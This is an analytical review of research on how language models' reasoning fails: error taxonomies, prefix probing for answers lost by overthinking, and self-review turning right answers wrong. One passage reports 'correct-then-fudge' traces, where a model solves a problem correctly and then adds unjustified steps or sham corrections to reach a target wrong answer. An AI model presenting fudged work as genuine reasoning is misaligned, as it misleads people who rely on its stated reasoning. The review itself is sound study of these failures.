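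Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' test was easier still, because guessing would score 50% and a random alternative such as "unit conversion error" is often obviously wrong. A harder test gave a weaker result. They reworded the analyst's instructions, ran the analyst again and compared 100 pairs of labels by hand. In 75 pairs, the two labels described the same error at different levels of detail or precision. In the other 25, they named different errors, though the researchers suggest that some of these may be different names for the same mistake.

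The agreement among Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' annotators is more impressive, because they worked from the steps. It is a raw percentage, but chance explains only part of it. If the figures refer to the five main categories, two people labelling at random in the observed proportions would agree about 30% of the time. The guidelines probably also raised agreement by telling annotators to mark an error when in doubt, since such a rule makes people more consistent but not necessarily more accurate.

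This result may be compatible with Yeadon and colleagues' low figure. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues counted agreement on each step, and many steps are easy. To agree on the *first* false step, two people have to agree on every step up to that point. If they agree on 90.7% of steps, the average in the puzzle study, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all of the first eight steps only 46% of the time. The physics problems were also much harder than the puzzles, so comparing the two studies does not isolate the effect of how agreement was counted. Still, a high score for labelling steps does not imply a high score for locating the first error.

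The weaker match between GPT-4o and people may come partly from their different instructions. People were told to call a step a compounded failure if its premise and conclusion were both false. GPT-4o was told to assume the premise was true and then check whether the conclusion followed. In step 3 of the ticket trace, 15 follows from taking a quarter of 60. A model that followed the prompt literally would mark the premise wrong and the conclusion right, and label the step "fortuitous correctness".

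### One label or several

A single label per trace makes counting simple, since the shares add up to 100%. It also requires a rule for choosing among errors, and the rules differ. Yari and Koto label the first erroneous step, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues the first *major* error, and Barua and colleagues the most critical mistake.

A gap in a model's reasoning can be different from the error that makes its answer wrong, as an example from Ashury-Tahan and colleagues shows. The question asks for all ordered triples of positive whole numbers with a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001. The solutions are 10, 10 and 1 in any order, which makes three triples. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite searched downwards from 12 for the largest number and stopped at 10 without ruling out 9. It found all three triples but put only one in its final answer. The unfinished search is a gap in the proof, but it did not affect the answer,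 because no solution has 9 as its largest number. The answer was wrong because it omitted the other two triples. The analyst's label, "incomplete solution set", covers both faults without distinguishing them.

A single label can also hide a second error that would have made the answer wrong on its own. One of Yari and Koto's examples asks for the largest imaginary part of a complex number *z* with |1 + *z* + *z*²| = 4. An algebra slip left the model with the equation (¼ + y²)² + (y − ½)² = 16. It then gave √15/2 as the largest y, "by trial and error or solving the quadratic". That value does not satisfy even the mistaken equation, whose left side comes to about 18. The correct answer to the original problem is √19/2. "Calculation error" describes the slip, but fixing only the slip would still leave a model that states a solution without finding it.

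Giving a trace several labels avoids this loss but makes the results harder to interpret. Riddell and colleagues found about five failures per trace, so a failure may predict wrong answers only because it tends to appear alongside another one. For example, when the model alternated between reasoning and using tools, traces labeled with excessive speculation were about 1.5 times as likely as others to contain a correct diagnosis. When the model wrote a plan first and then carried it out, they were less than a quarter as likely. Execution errors, such as reaching the step limit, may explain much of this difference, since they occurred in 80.6% of the traces with this label in the planning setup and 0.5% in the other.

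The best compromise for finding a repair is probably to label every distinct error, mark those carried over from earlier steps, and separately record which one made the answer wrong. This takes more work, and the last task often requires running a test as well as reading the steps.

### Symptom or cause

Some labels describe what a reader can see in the text, such as "repetition" or "missing required element", while others give the cause, such as "lacks the required concept". Most taxonomies mix the two, but the difference matters when choosing a repair. In Rao and colleagues' tests, the token limit cut short some GPT-4o traces. Labeling these "incomplete reasoning" would describe the text accurately but wrongly suggest training the model to reason more thoroughly.

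Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge the problem with an example from biology. A model writes that mRNA carries amino acids to the ribosome, a job that tRNA does. The model may have the fact wrong or may have confused the roles of the two molecules, and it would write the same sentence either way. Yet they ask the analyst to look for a cause by describing a weakness in the model's thinking, not merely to report that it "selected the wrong answer". The plain report is the better label for some failures, such as Claude Sonnet 4's traces with replaced conclusions, which contained no faulty thought to name. ErrorAtlas does have a subdivision for such cases, called "Correct Reasoning, Wrong Choice".

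Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call their main finding "phantom recall". The term identifies the cause of a failure, which is that the model reproduces a memorised solution that no longer fits. In one of their puzzles, three ants at the corners of a triangle all "randomly pick the clockwise direction" and start walking. The question is how likely two are to collide. The reference answer is 0, since they all walk the same way. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4, the answer to the classic puzzle, where each ant chooses its direction at random.

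Recall is a natural explanation, but one of the three responses contains an explicit statement that it was interpreting the odd phrase as "randomly pick a direction". That model had apparently detected the odd wording and treated it as a mistake in the question. The label "prompt misinterpretation" would fit all three responses because it doesn't specify why the misreading happened. Comparing sets of puzzles gives stronger evidence for recall. The leading models were nearly perfect on the originals, but the best of them, OpenAI's o3, solved only 59.7% of the variants. This supports recall as a common cause across the collection, but doesn't show that it caused the error in any particular trace.

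A better test of a causal label is to remove the supposed cause and see whether the failure goes away. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues partly did this by writing a prompt aimed at the errors they had found. They told the model not to use outside knowledge, memorised solutions or unstated assumptions, and to understand, solve and verify in turn. Accuracy rose by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points on all five small models. But the prompt made all these changes at once, so the gain could have come from the ban on memorised solutions, the extra checking or both. They could have learned more by testing a separate prompt for each suspected cause.

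Until someone runs such a test, it is safer to record symptom and cause separately. In the ticket trace, the symptom is that step 3 takes the discount from the sale price. The cause could be a weak grasp of percentages, a habit of applying a percentage to the nearest number, or a one-off slip, so the cause entry should be "unknown".

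## How does further reasoning lose a correct answer?

Taxonomies label what is wrong with a step, but some failures are notable because the model had the correct answer earlier. In the ticket trace, the model has the right price at step 2 and submits a wrong one at step 5. Researchers call this harmful overthinking when it happens within one continuous trace rather than in a separate review pass. In many traces, unlike this one, the model doesn't write out an early answer, so researchers need a way to find out what it would have answered partway through.

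### Forcing an answer early

The usual method is prefix probing. A prefix is the part of a trace up to a chosen point, and the method works like this:

1. Let the model write its whole trace and record the final answer.
2. Cut the trace after each step, and also before the first one.
3. Add a phrase that ends the reasoning, so that the model has to answer at once.
4. Record whether that forced answer matches the reference answer.

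Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, used the phrase "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem", followed by the opening of an answer box. They treated each line of a trace as a step. For the ticket trace, the forced answers might look like this:

| Prefix | Forced answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| No steps | 75 | No |
| Step 1 | 80 | Yes |
| Steps 1–2 | 80 | Yes |
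| Steps 1–3 | 80 | Yes |
| Steps 1–4 | 75 | No |
| Whole trace | 75 | No |

The first correct prefix here ends at step 1, before 80 appears in the trace, because the model can already calculate the price from what it has written.

For a trace of *N* steps, let *zᵢ* be 1 if the answer after step *i* is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first correct prefix ends at the smallest *i* for which *zᵢ* = 1. A trace shows harmful overthinking if it has a correct prefix but *z_N* = 0. The harmful-overthinking rate, *H*, is the fraction of all problems that have a correct prefix but a wrong final answer. If the final answer is right, Caldarella and colleagues call the steps after the first correct prefix verbose overthinking, which wastes effort but does no harm.

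### How often it happens

Caldarella and colleagues tested two language models on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Model and test | No reasoning | Full trace | Stop at first correct prefix | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
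| Intern-S1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| Intern-S1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

Qwen3's AIME traces averaged about 372 steps, while the first correct prefix was about 30 steps long. The competition has only 30 problems, so the AIME figures are less precise than they look.

The last two columns are one measurement. Stopping at the first correct prefix solves every problem that has one, so its accuracy is always the full-trace accuracy plus *H*. Finding that prefix requires the reference answer, so a better stopping rule can't be expected to reach 91.7% in practice.

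Most of the study concerns models that reason about images. These models also lose correct answers, and they do so more often on harder tests. For R1-VL, one of the five models, the rate was 7.8% on questions about diagrams and 15.7% on MathVerse, a set of visual mathematics problems. Caldarella and colleagues also followed traces beyond the first correct prefix. The chance that the forced answer was still right fell quickly, then levelled off at about 20% after 100 further steps. However, only long traces have 100 further steps, and models tend to write long traces on problems they find hard.

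### How much of it is guessing?

Prefix probing counts a lucky guess as a correct answer. Whenever a researcher interrupts the model, it must choose an option even if its reasoning hasn't established which one is right, and sometimes it will choose correctly by chance.

Suppose a model guesses independently and at random among four options at each of nine probes and again for its final answer. The chance that at least one probe is right is 1 − 0.75⁹, or about 92%, and the chance that the final answer is wrong is 75%. The model would therefore show answer loss on (1 − 0.75⁹) × 0.75, or about 69%, of questions, even though it never knew the answer to any of them.

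A model can reach the right answer by chance at some step even when there are many possible answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that picked one at random at each of 372 steps would hit the right one at least once about 31% of the time.

Real models don't guess afresh at every step, since neighbouring prefixes share almost all their text. Qwen3's results on GPQA also rule out pure guessing. The model got 44.2% of the questions wrong, and only half of those traces had a correct prefix. Its traces averaged about 125 steps, and independent guesses over that many steps would have hit the right option at least once in practically all of them. But guessing could still explain many of the losses in the half that did have a correct prefix.

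Caldarella and colleagues answer the objection by comparing question formats. If lucky guesses caused the losses, they argue, multiple-choice questions should show more losses, because the right answer is easier to hit. Instead, the loss rate was 11% for multiple-choice questions and 24% for free-form ones. This is some evidence against guessing, but the free-form questions come from the mathematics benchmarks, where traces are generally longer and so have more probes. A guesser choosing among ten plausible values over 40 probes would show answer loss 89% of the time, compared with 57% for one choosing among four options over five probes.

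They also repeated the probing with other random seeds, another stopping phrase and another program for extracting answers. The problems kept nearly the same order when ranked by the length of the first correct prefix. The measurement is therefore repeatable, but this is little evidence of whether the model was guessing, because most of the agreement could come from problems that the model answers at once or never solves.

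*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) gets very different results with a stricter definition, which counts a model as committed to the right answer only from the point after which every forced answer is right. In every combination of models tested, at most 18.8% of traces had reached that point halfway through, and at most 44.4% had reached it by 80% of the way through. The models could often answer correctly before any reasoning, but became less able to do so partway through. A model interrupted mid-calculation may not have an answer ready, so a wrong answer after a right one does not necessarily mean that the model has rejected the right answer.

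Another approach is to measure how strongly a model favours each answer. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, let models continue 16 times from each of many points in a trace and counted the answers they reached. They sort wrong traces into four kinds:

- **Never discovered:** the right answer is never the most common one.
- **Escape:** it is the most common at the start but not at the end.
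- **Failed rescue:** it becomes the most common partway through, then loses the lead.
- **Stochastic miss:** it is still the most common at the end, but this particular trace gave another answer.

Escape and failed rescue are better evidence of answer loss than a single forced answer because one lucky draw can't produce them, but they don't completely rule out guessing. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues count a tie as a lead, so if a model guesses evenly among four options, the right one will lead at a quarter of the points or more. Requiring the right answer in, say, 12 of 16 continuations would help, because a model guessing this way would almost never meet that threshold. Also, most of the sixteen models they tested were not reasoning models, and none could write more than 600 tokens.

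### Fragile correctness

Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, used a kind of prefix probing that needs less compute. They cut each trace at every tenth of its length and recorded the probability the model gave each option letter. They found that models answered correctly without reasoning but incorrectly after the full trace on 7% to 11% of questions in GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, and on 4% to 5% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad test with up to ten options per question.

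An experiment on Google's Gemma 4 12B used this method to look for "fragile correctness", a state in which the model favours the right answer but is liable to move away from it with further reasoning. The test set was 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions and all 198 in GPQA Diamond. The model had the right answer at some earlier checkpoint but lost it on 179 of the 1,198 questions (14.9%). A narrower count, called normalised loss, left 52 (4.3%).

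The three sets of GPQA results show how much a loss rate depends on the number of probes:

| Models | Earlier probes per trace | Observed loss | Independent guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Qwen3 and gpt-oss models | 1 | 7–11% | 19% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 9 | 28.8% | 69% |
| Qwen3 | About 125 | 22.1% | 75% |

All the observed rates are well below the guesser's, as expected, because the models can answer many of the questions without guessing. But Gemma would have had the same loss rate if it had guessed on about 42% of the GPQA questions and kept its answers on the rest.

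The experimenter then reran the questions on which Gemma had lost a correct answer. Gemma lost it again in 46.8% of cases, much more often than on questions from the control groups, so the losses cluster on certain questions. But this doesn't show that the model was in a fragile state, because a model that was only guessing would repeat the loss even more often, 69% of the time with four options and 55% with ten. There is better evidence in about a quarter of the reruns, where Gemma gave the right answer a probability above 0.9 at some checkpoint and still ended up wrong. A model dividing its guesses among several options would not do that. But a high probability doesn't prove that a model knows the answer, since Ballon and colleagues found that confidence rises along a trace for wrong answers as well as right ones.

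A reader of the experiment pointed out that rerunning a whole question may measure its difficulty more than the model's state at the checkpoint. The reader proposed keeping the trace up to the correct checkpoint, removing the stopping phrase and sampling several continuations from there. If most of them failed, the state would have been fragile. The experimenter agreed that this result would add some evidence of fragility, but replied that it would not rule out guessing, because a model that had reached the right option by luck would also miss it in most continuations.

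When a checkpoint is chosen because a single forced answer there was correct, that answer may have been a lucky guess. Measuring how often the model answers correctly from that checkpoint, both when forced to stop and when allowed to continue, would largely remove this problem. If both rates are around 30%, the model is probably guessing. If it is right 90% of the time when stopped but only 30% when it continues, the further reasoning is causing it to lose the correct answer.

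### What goes wrong after the right answer

Caldarella and colleagues also examined what the image models wrote between the last correct prefix and the end of the trace. A judge model, Qwen3.6-35B, compared that prefix with the end of the trace and assigned each case one main cause. The averages below weight the five models equally.

| Benchmark | Visual error | Calculation error | Logical error |
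|---|---|---|---|
| VMCBench | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| MathVision | 50% | 10% | 41% |
| MathVista | 43% | 13% | 44% |
| MMStar | 52% | 6% | 42% |
| MathVerse | 28% | 15% | 58% |
| AI2D | 53% | 1% | 46% |

A visual error is a misreading of the picture. In one trace, a model correctly counted six missing bricks, then misdescribed part of the wall and changed its answer to five. In a trace with a calculation error, the model reached the correct angle, 65°, but later derived *x* = 61° from 2*x* = 23°.

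The logical category covers the remaining cases, including contradictions and changes of answer without new evidence. In one example, the model had to identify what would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web. It first answered krill, which was correct, but then switched to herring, even though it wrote in its explanation that herring would increase.

Calculation errors were not the most common cause for any model on any benchmark. The split between the other two causes is less certain, because a single judge model assigned all the labels and had to choose a main cause even in ambiguous cases. If a model picks the right option by chance and then switches to another without giving a reason, the judge would also label that a logical error. Part of the 41% to 58% attributed to logical errors may therefore be guessing rather than faulty logic.

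### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

Reasoning can improve accuracy overall even if it loses some correct answers. In Ballon and colleagues' tests, accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose from 31–42% with no reasoning to 49–73% with the full trace, because models gained many more correct answers than they lost. Replacing the trace with random text of the same length, or with the reasoning from another question, removed the benefit, so the benefit comes from the content of the trace and not merely its length.

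The one exception was Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy fell sharply between 90% and 100% of the trace. This apparent loss of right answers was largely a side effect of how the researchers read the answer. The model often wrote its answer in a box near the end, and this formatting pushed the next-token probabilities towards the letter A.

Accuracy can fall when researchers make a model continue after it has tried to stop. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, did this by repeatedly replacing the marker that ends the reasoning with the word "Wait". On grade-school mathematics problems, the accuracy of a small DeepSeek model rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens. By 15,980 tokens, accuracy had fallen to 70.3%. The accuracy of two larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters, also rose and then fell. Earlier work reviewed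 in *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found the same inverted-U pattern as reasoning gets longer.

Ghosal and colleagues explain the pattern by a growing spread in the model's answers. In their simplified picture, answers fall along a line in a bell curve whose centre is a distance *d* from the target. If *v* is the variance of the answers plus the width of the target (also expressed as a variance), the average reward is proportional to

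exp(−*d*² / 2*v*) / √*v*

This is largest when *v* = *d*². When the centre is off target, a wider spread helps at first because more answers land near the target, then hurts because too many land elsewhere. When the centre is close to the target, any extra spread hurts. The measurements partly fit this explanation. As the small model's reasoning grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens, the entropy of its answers, a measure of how varied they are, rose from 0.23 to 2.79.

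Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the early gains are an illusion produced by randomness. Their explanation fits the later decline better than the early rise. A model that is right 82% of the time has far more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct, so spreading its answers at random should lower its accuracy from the start. The model therefore probably did correct some mistakes with the first extra tokens. The experiment differs from ordinary overthinking because the added "Wait" may suggest that the previous answer was wrong.

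Other evidence suggests that answers become less consistent as reasoning gets longer. Anthropic found that the longer models reasoned, the more their errors varied between runs, on both science questions and programming tasks. But hard problems could cause both the longer reasoning and the varied errors.

Accuracy can also drop at the highest effort settings of commercial models. According to Anthropic's system card, Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model since superseded, scored lower on the software engineering benchmark SWE-Bench Pro at its "max" effort level than at the level below. Anthropic describes "max" as using more tokens to get better results. This comparison alone doesn't establish answer loss, because the two scores come from separate runs and nobody has shown that the failed runs at "max" contained a working solution earlier.

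Small differences between separate runs can also be noise. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) had two small models attempt mathematics problems from scratch with increasing token budgets. One of them, Gemma 4 E4B, had a lower success rate at some larger budget than at the previous one on 18 of 40 problems, and on five the rate fell by at least 50 percentage points. Bulut treats this as overthinking. But with only four attempts at each budget, a problem that a model solves half the time would show a drop that large between two given budgets about 14% of the time by chance.

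### Can a model stop in time?

Caldarella and colleagues tried a stopping rule that doesn't need the reference answer. It makes the model give an answer after every step and ends the reasoning once that answer has stayed the same for a set number of steps.

| Rule | Accuracy | Average steps | Reported loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 66.5% | 17.2 | 10.1% |
| Same answer for five steps | 64.3% | 8.9 | 18.4% |
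| Same answer for two steps | 63.2% | 5.1 | 14.1% |

The early-stopping rule cut much of the reasoning but lowered accuracy, and the reported loss rate rose. Caldarella and colleagues suggest that stopping early can end a trace before the model corrects an error. The rule also does not distinguish settled right answers from settled wrong ones.

The size of the increase in the loss rate is doubtful. Accuracy plus the loss rate should equal the share of problems with at least one correct prefix, which is 76.6% for the full traces. Shortening the same traces can't raise that share, yet the two figures for the five-step rule add up to 82.7%. If the traces and the definition were the same, the rule's loss rate could be at most 12.3%. The rows may come from different runs or use different denominators. The fall in accuracy still shows that the rule doesn't solve the problem.

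Simply limiting length sometimes works better. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) reports that a limit of 12,000 words improved accuracy on two years of AIME problems. Limits of 5,000 and especially 2,000 words made accuracy collapse, because many productive traces are long.

The Gemma experimenter trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations at each checkpoint to detect losses before they happened. One classifier predicted whether the current answer was right and the final one would be wrong. Stopping the model when a classifier flagged a checkpoint increased accuracy by at most 5.2% on questions with an answer loss and 8.3% on those with a normalised loss. These gains are weak, particularly since the experimenter measured them only on questions where stopping early could have helped. Only 1,085 of 13,500 checkpoints preceded a loss, so the training data contained few examples.

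Such classifiers may also learn to recognise hard questions instead of traces that are about to go wrong. Bulut tested this with a classifier that read a DeepSeek model's activations after four tokens and predicted whether the final answer would be right. It ranked a successful attempt above a failed one about 85% of the time when the attempts were at different problems, but only 49.6% of the time, no better than chance, when they were at the same problem. A detector of answer loss needs to beat chance on attempts at the same problem, because a signal that depends only on the question can't be used to decide when the model should stop.

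Ghosal and colleagues avoid the stopping problem by splitting the token budget among several independent traces and taking a majority vote. With about 16,000 tokens per grade-school problem, this raised the small model's accuracy by 10.1%, whereas repeated "Wait" prompts lowered it by 11.8%. As with the Tower of Hanoi, voting fails if most traces go wrong in the same way.

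## Why does a refinement step turn right answers wrong?

A model can also lose a correct answer after it has submitted one, if it is asked to check its work. Unlike answer loss within one trace, this happens in a separate pass that starts from a finished answer. The usual procedure calls the same model three times:

1. Draft: the model answers the question.
2. Critique: the model rereads the question and its draft, and reports any problems.
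3. Revision: the model answers again, taking the critique into account.

The revised answer then replaces the draft. Some versions combine the last two calls. Researchers call the procedure intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no outside information, such as test results or the reference answer.

### Three ways to spoil a correct draft

Suppose the draft for the ticket problem reads: "60 is 75% of the original price, so the original price was 60 / 0.75 = 80, which is 25% more than 60." The answer is right. The closing remark is false, since 80 is a third more than 60, but it does no harm. A review could spoil this draft in at least three ways:

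- It invents a fault. The critique objects that the discount should be a quarter of 60, and the revision gives 75.
- It repairs a harmless flaw badly. The critique correctly points out that 80 is not 25% more than 60. The revision should delete the remark, but instead changes the answer to fit it and gives 75.
- It reviews the wrong problem. The critique treats 60 as the price before the discount, and the revision gives 45.

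In the second case the critique is accurate, so a model that was better at finding faults could still lose the answer.

### The break-even condition

Let *a* be the share of drafts that are right, *r* the share of right drafts that the review spoils, and *c* the share of wrong drafts that it fixes. The review gains (1 − *a*)*c* and loses *ar*, so it improves accuracy only when

(1 − *a*)*c* > *ar*

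With *a* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.05, the review spoils 4 of every 80 right drafts. It therefore has to fix more than 4 of the 20 wrong ones, so *c* must exceed 0.2. The requirement rises steeply with the accuracy of the drafts:

| Drafts that are right | Fix rate needed if the review spoils 5% of them |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 75% | 15% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 45% |
| 95% | 95% |

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same condition and notes that at 95% accuracy, no fix rate can make up for a spoil rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%. Stronger models may also make errors that are harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of a DeepSeek model's. Repeated review fixed 68% of GPT-3.5's errors and about 20% of the DeepSeek model's.

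On yes/no questions, every change of answer either spoils a right draft or fixes a wrong one. A model that changed its answers at random would spoil right drafts at the same rate as it fixed wrong ones, so it would lose accuracy whenever more than half its drafts were right. Tianzhu Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gave 11 models the same drafts on yes/no reading questions with five review prompts. All five prompts lowered average accuracy, and the neutral prompt lowered it least. When prompts pushed the models to switch, the additional changes spoiled more answers than they fixed.

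### MatSciBench

In *MatSciBench*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried the three-call procedure on college-level materials science questions. They tested five "non-thinking" models, which are not trained to reason at length before answering: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Maverick. Across the five, the review made 342 answers worse and 233 better, a net loss of 2.1 percentage points.

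The published accuracies imply that about two-thirds of the drafts were right. By that estimate, the review made about 10% of the right drafts wrong and fixed about 14% of the wrong ones. It needed to fix more than 20% of the wrong ones to break even.

In 69.6% of the cases where refinement turned a right answer wrong, the main cause was a critique that found fault with the correct draft. The other causes were needless changes to rounding or precision (8.7%), new calculation errors (6.9%), confused knowledge (6.0%), constraints that were not in the question (5.4%) and errors in extracting the answer (3.3%). Inventing a constraint is close to reviewing the wrong problem, which happened in one of Rathva's cross-checks.

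The prompts probably contributed. The model first had to "find problems with your answer" and then improve the answer based on those problems, and neither prompt included the option of leaving a sound answer alone. Zhang and colleagues also point out that checking a materials science solution takes nearly as much knowledge as solving the problem. In 56.1% of the cases where a wrong draft stayed wrong, the model had just repeated its answer.

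The net loss was 2.6% on easy questions, 1.8% on medium ones and 1.1% on hard ones. The models got fewer hard questions right in their first drafts, so they had fewer right answers to spoil and more wrong ones to fix. If the spoil and fix rates were the same at every level, a fall of about six percentage points in draft accuracy would explain the whole difference between easy and hard. The smaller loss therefore doesn't show that the models reviewed hard questions more skilfully. The figure for hard questions is also imprecise, because there are at most 209 of them and a 1.1% loss across five models is a net loss of about 11 answers or fewer.

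### The early finding and what has changed

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, were among the first to show that reviewing its own answers could lower a model's accuracy. On 200 grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. Earlier studies had reported gains, but they had used the reference answers to decide when to stop revising. The models therefore never revised a right draft, so they could not turn one wrong. When GPT-4's revisions were stopped in the same way, its accuracy rose to 97.5%.

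GPT-4 had 191 right drafts and 9 wrong ones, and after the first review it had eight fewer right answers. Reitich works out from these totals that the review must have turned between 8 and 17 right answers wrong, and could have fixed anywhere from none to all nine of the wrong ones.

The problem persisted with a more neutral prompt. Huang and colleagues tried three critique prompts on GPT-4 Turbo, including one that told the model to assume the answer might be correct or incorrect. Accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 91.5% to between 88.0% and 91.0% after one review, depending on the prompt, though the smallest drop is a single question.

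Newer models often do better. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, 2026) tested five models, including DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found that reviewing their own answers usually raised the models' scores. The gains were largest on satisfiability problems, where the model must find true/false values that make a logical formula true. Solutions to these problems are hard to find but easy to check. At most 2.1% of all answers to them went from right to wrong, compared with up to 13.25% on the other reasoning tests.

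However, some of the gains came because the drafts were weak, not because the reviews were careful. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, only 13.5% of DeepSeek V3.1's drafts were right, and with accuracy that low, many of those were probably lucky guesses. The review turned 63% of the right drafts wrong and fixed just 17% of the wrong ones. Accuracy still rose to 20% because there were so many more wrong drafts, but the same rates would sharply lower the accuracy of a model that was usually right.

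Training has also made models better at repairing their own reasoning as they write it. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in partly written solutions and had models continue from there. DeepSeek-R1 solved 89.3% of grade-school problems, down from 96.4% without the planted errors, while the much smaller Command R7B fell from 88.0% to 10.8%. These results show how well models fix errors within one trace, but they don't measure how often a model damages a finished, correct solution.

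Tianzhu Zhang compared 29 open-weight models on three tests and found that review still lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 model-test combinations.

### "Refining Over Resampling"

*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest contrary evidence. Its method samples eight traces for each problem and puts each one through four rounds of continuation, critique and correction. A majority vote then picks the final answer. In tests of four small open models on five mathematics benchmarks, more majority answers went from wrong to right across the rounds than from right to wrong. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0% on MATH500 with this method, compared with 29.4% with a plain vote among eight traces.

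Several differences in design could explain why their result differs from that of MatSciBench:

- **The vote:** One spoiled trace rarely changes a majority. For individual traces, Bilal and colleagues found that the correction step did net harm for some models in some rounds.
- **The critique:** The critic could confirm that a trace was correct, and the corrector could then leave it alone.
- **The starting accuracy:** If 29.4% of answers are right and review spoils 5% of them, it needs to fix only about 2% of the wrong ones. At MatSciBench's starting accuracy, it would need to fix about 10%.
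- **The amount of computation:** Each trace took 13 model calls instead of one, or 104 calls per problem instead of eight. The comparison did not include a plain vote with the same amount of computation.

The critique also seems to have contributed little. When the researchers removed it and kept the other steps, Qwen2.5-1.5B still scored 55.6% on MATH500, so most of the improvement must have come from continuing and rewriting the traces. Some of the improvement may not reflect better reasoning. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) warns that in small and mid-sized models, format repair can look like self-correction. If a grader can't read the first answer and a second pass restates it in a readable format, the grader will mark the same answer wrong and then right.

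One geometry problem in the appendix shows how the vote can hide a trace's change from a right answer to a wrong one. The correct angle is 28°. One of the eight traces had this answer after the second and third rounds but lost it in the fourth and ended with 112°. Five others ended with 28°, so the vote still gave the right answer.

The researchers present another of these traces as a successful correction, but its answer was 28° throughout. In the second round, the trace had reached a correct equation by misusing a theorem. The critique objected and proposed 124° + *x* + 90° = 180°, which would make *x* negative. The correction did not use that equation, but it rebuilt the argument with a new mistake, treating the angles at B and C as equal when AB = BC makes the angles at A and C equal. Because the answer stayed the same, a count of right and wrong answers can't show that the review replaced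 one faulty argument with another.

### When the prompt contains a target answer

A critique often proposes a specific new answer, which gives the model a target when it revises. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (Ikram, Huang et al., 2026) shows how much a target can distort a solution. To get realistic examples of students' mistakes, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 a problem and a wrong answer and told it to write the work of a seventh-grader who had made one plausible mistake. In some traces, the model solved the problem correctly and then added an unjustified step to reach the wrong answer, a pattern the researchers call "correct-then-fudge".

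In one problem, Julia buys a package of spoons, her husband gives her 5 more, she uses 3, and she has 12 left. The trace correctly solves *x* − 3 + 5 = 12 to get 10. Because the target was 4, the trace then subtracts 6, a number that isn't in the problem, to get a package size of 10 − 6 = 4. The stated reason is that Julia used 3 of her original spoons.

In another, the right answer is 18 vacuum cleaners and the target was 36. The trace contains the calculation 12 ÷ 2 × 3 = 18, followed by "Wait, that's not right" and a replacement, 12 × 3 ÷ 2 = 36. The replacement only reorders the original expression, so it still equals 18. The passage looks like a careful model correcting its own mistake unless the reader redoes the arithmetic.

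A judge model gave its lowest realism score to 23.8% of the 26,584 traces. That share includes both incoherent traces and correct-then-fudge ones, so it doesn't show how common either kind is. The judge also missed some, including one trace that passed the filters. It correctly works out that a driver must average 90 miles per hour for the rest of a trip, then gives the target answer of 60 because he had already been driving at 60.

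These traces are an extreme case, because the prompt told the model to end with a wrong answer. Ordinary review prompts don't, and a model given no target answer can move toward the right one instead. In a separate test, Ikram and colleagues gave models a student's flawed work with the final answer removed and told them to continue it without correcting anything. Claude Opus 4.6 still ended with the right answer 70.4% of the time. A review prompt is therefore safer without suggested answers, including the answer key, which may be wrong.

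### What external checks change

An external check can reduce how many right drafts the model has reason to doubt. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) expresses the fix rate as the chance that the check flags a wrong claim times the chance that the model then repairs it. The spoil rate is the chance of a false alarm times the chance that the model then breaks a correct claim. If a check raises false alarms on 2% of right drafts and the model spoils half of those, the spoil rate is 1%. If 80% of drafts are right, the review then has to fix only 4% of the wrong ones to break even.

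In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) built such a check for symbolic mathematics. While the model writes, a program picks out equations and tests whether the two sides agree numerically. If they don't, it stops the model, adds a note giving the two values and lets the model continue. This raised the accuracy of three open models by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points among answers with a flagged equation and did not clearly change among the rest.

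This check would not have helped with the ticket trace, where every equation is true. Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge that the check misses misread problems, wrong strategies and correct calculations that start from a mistaken premise.

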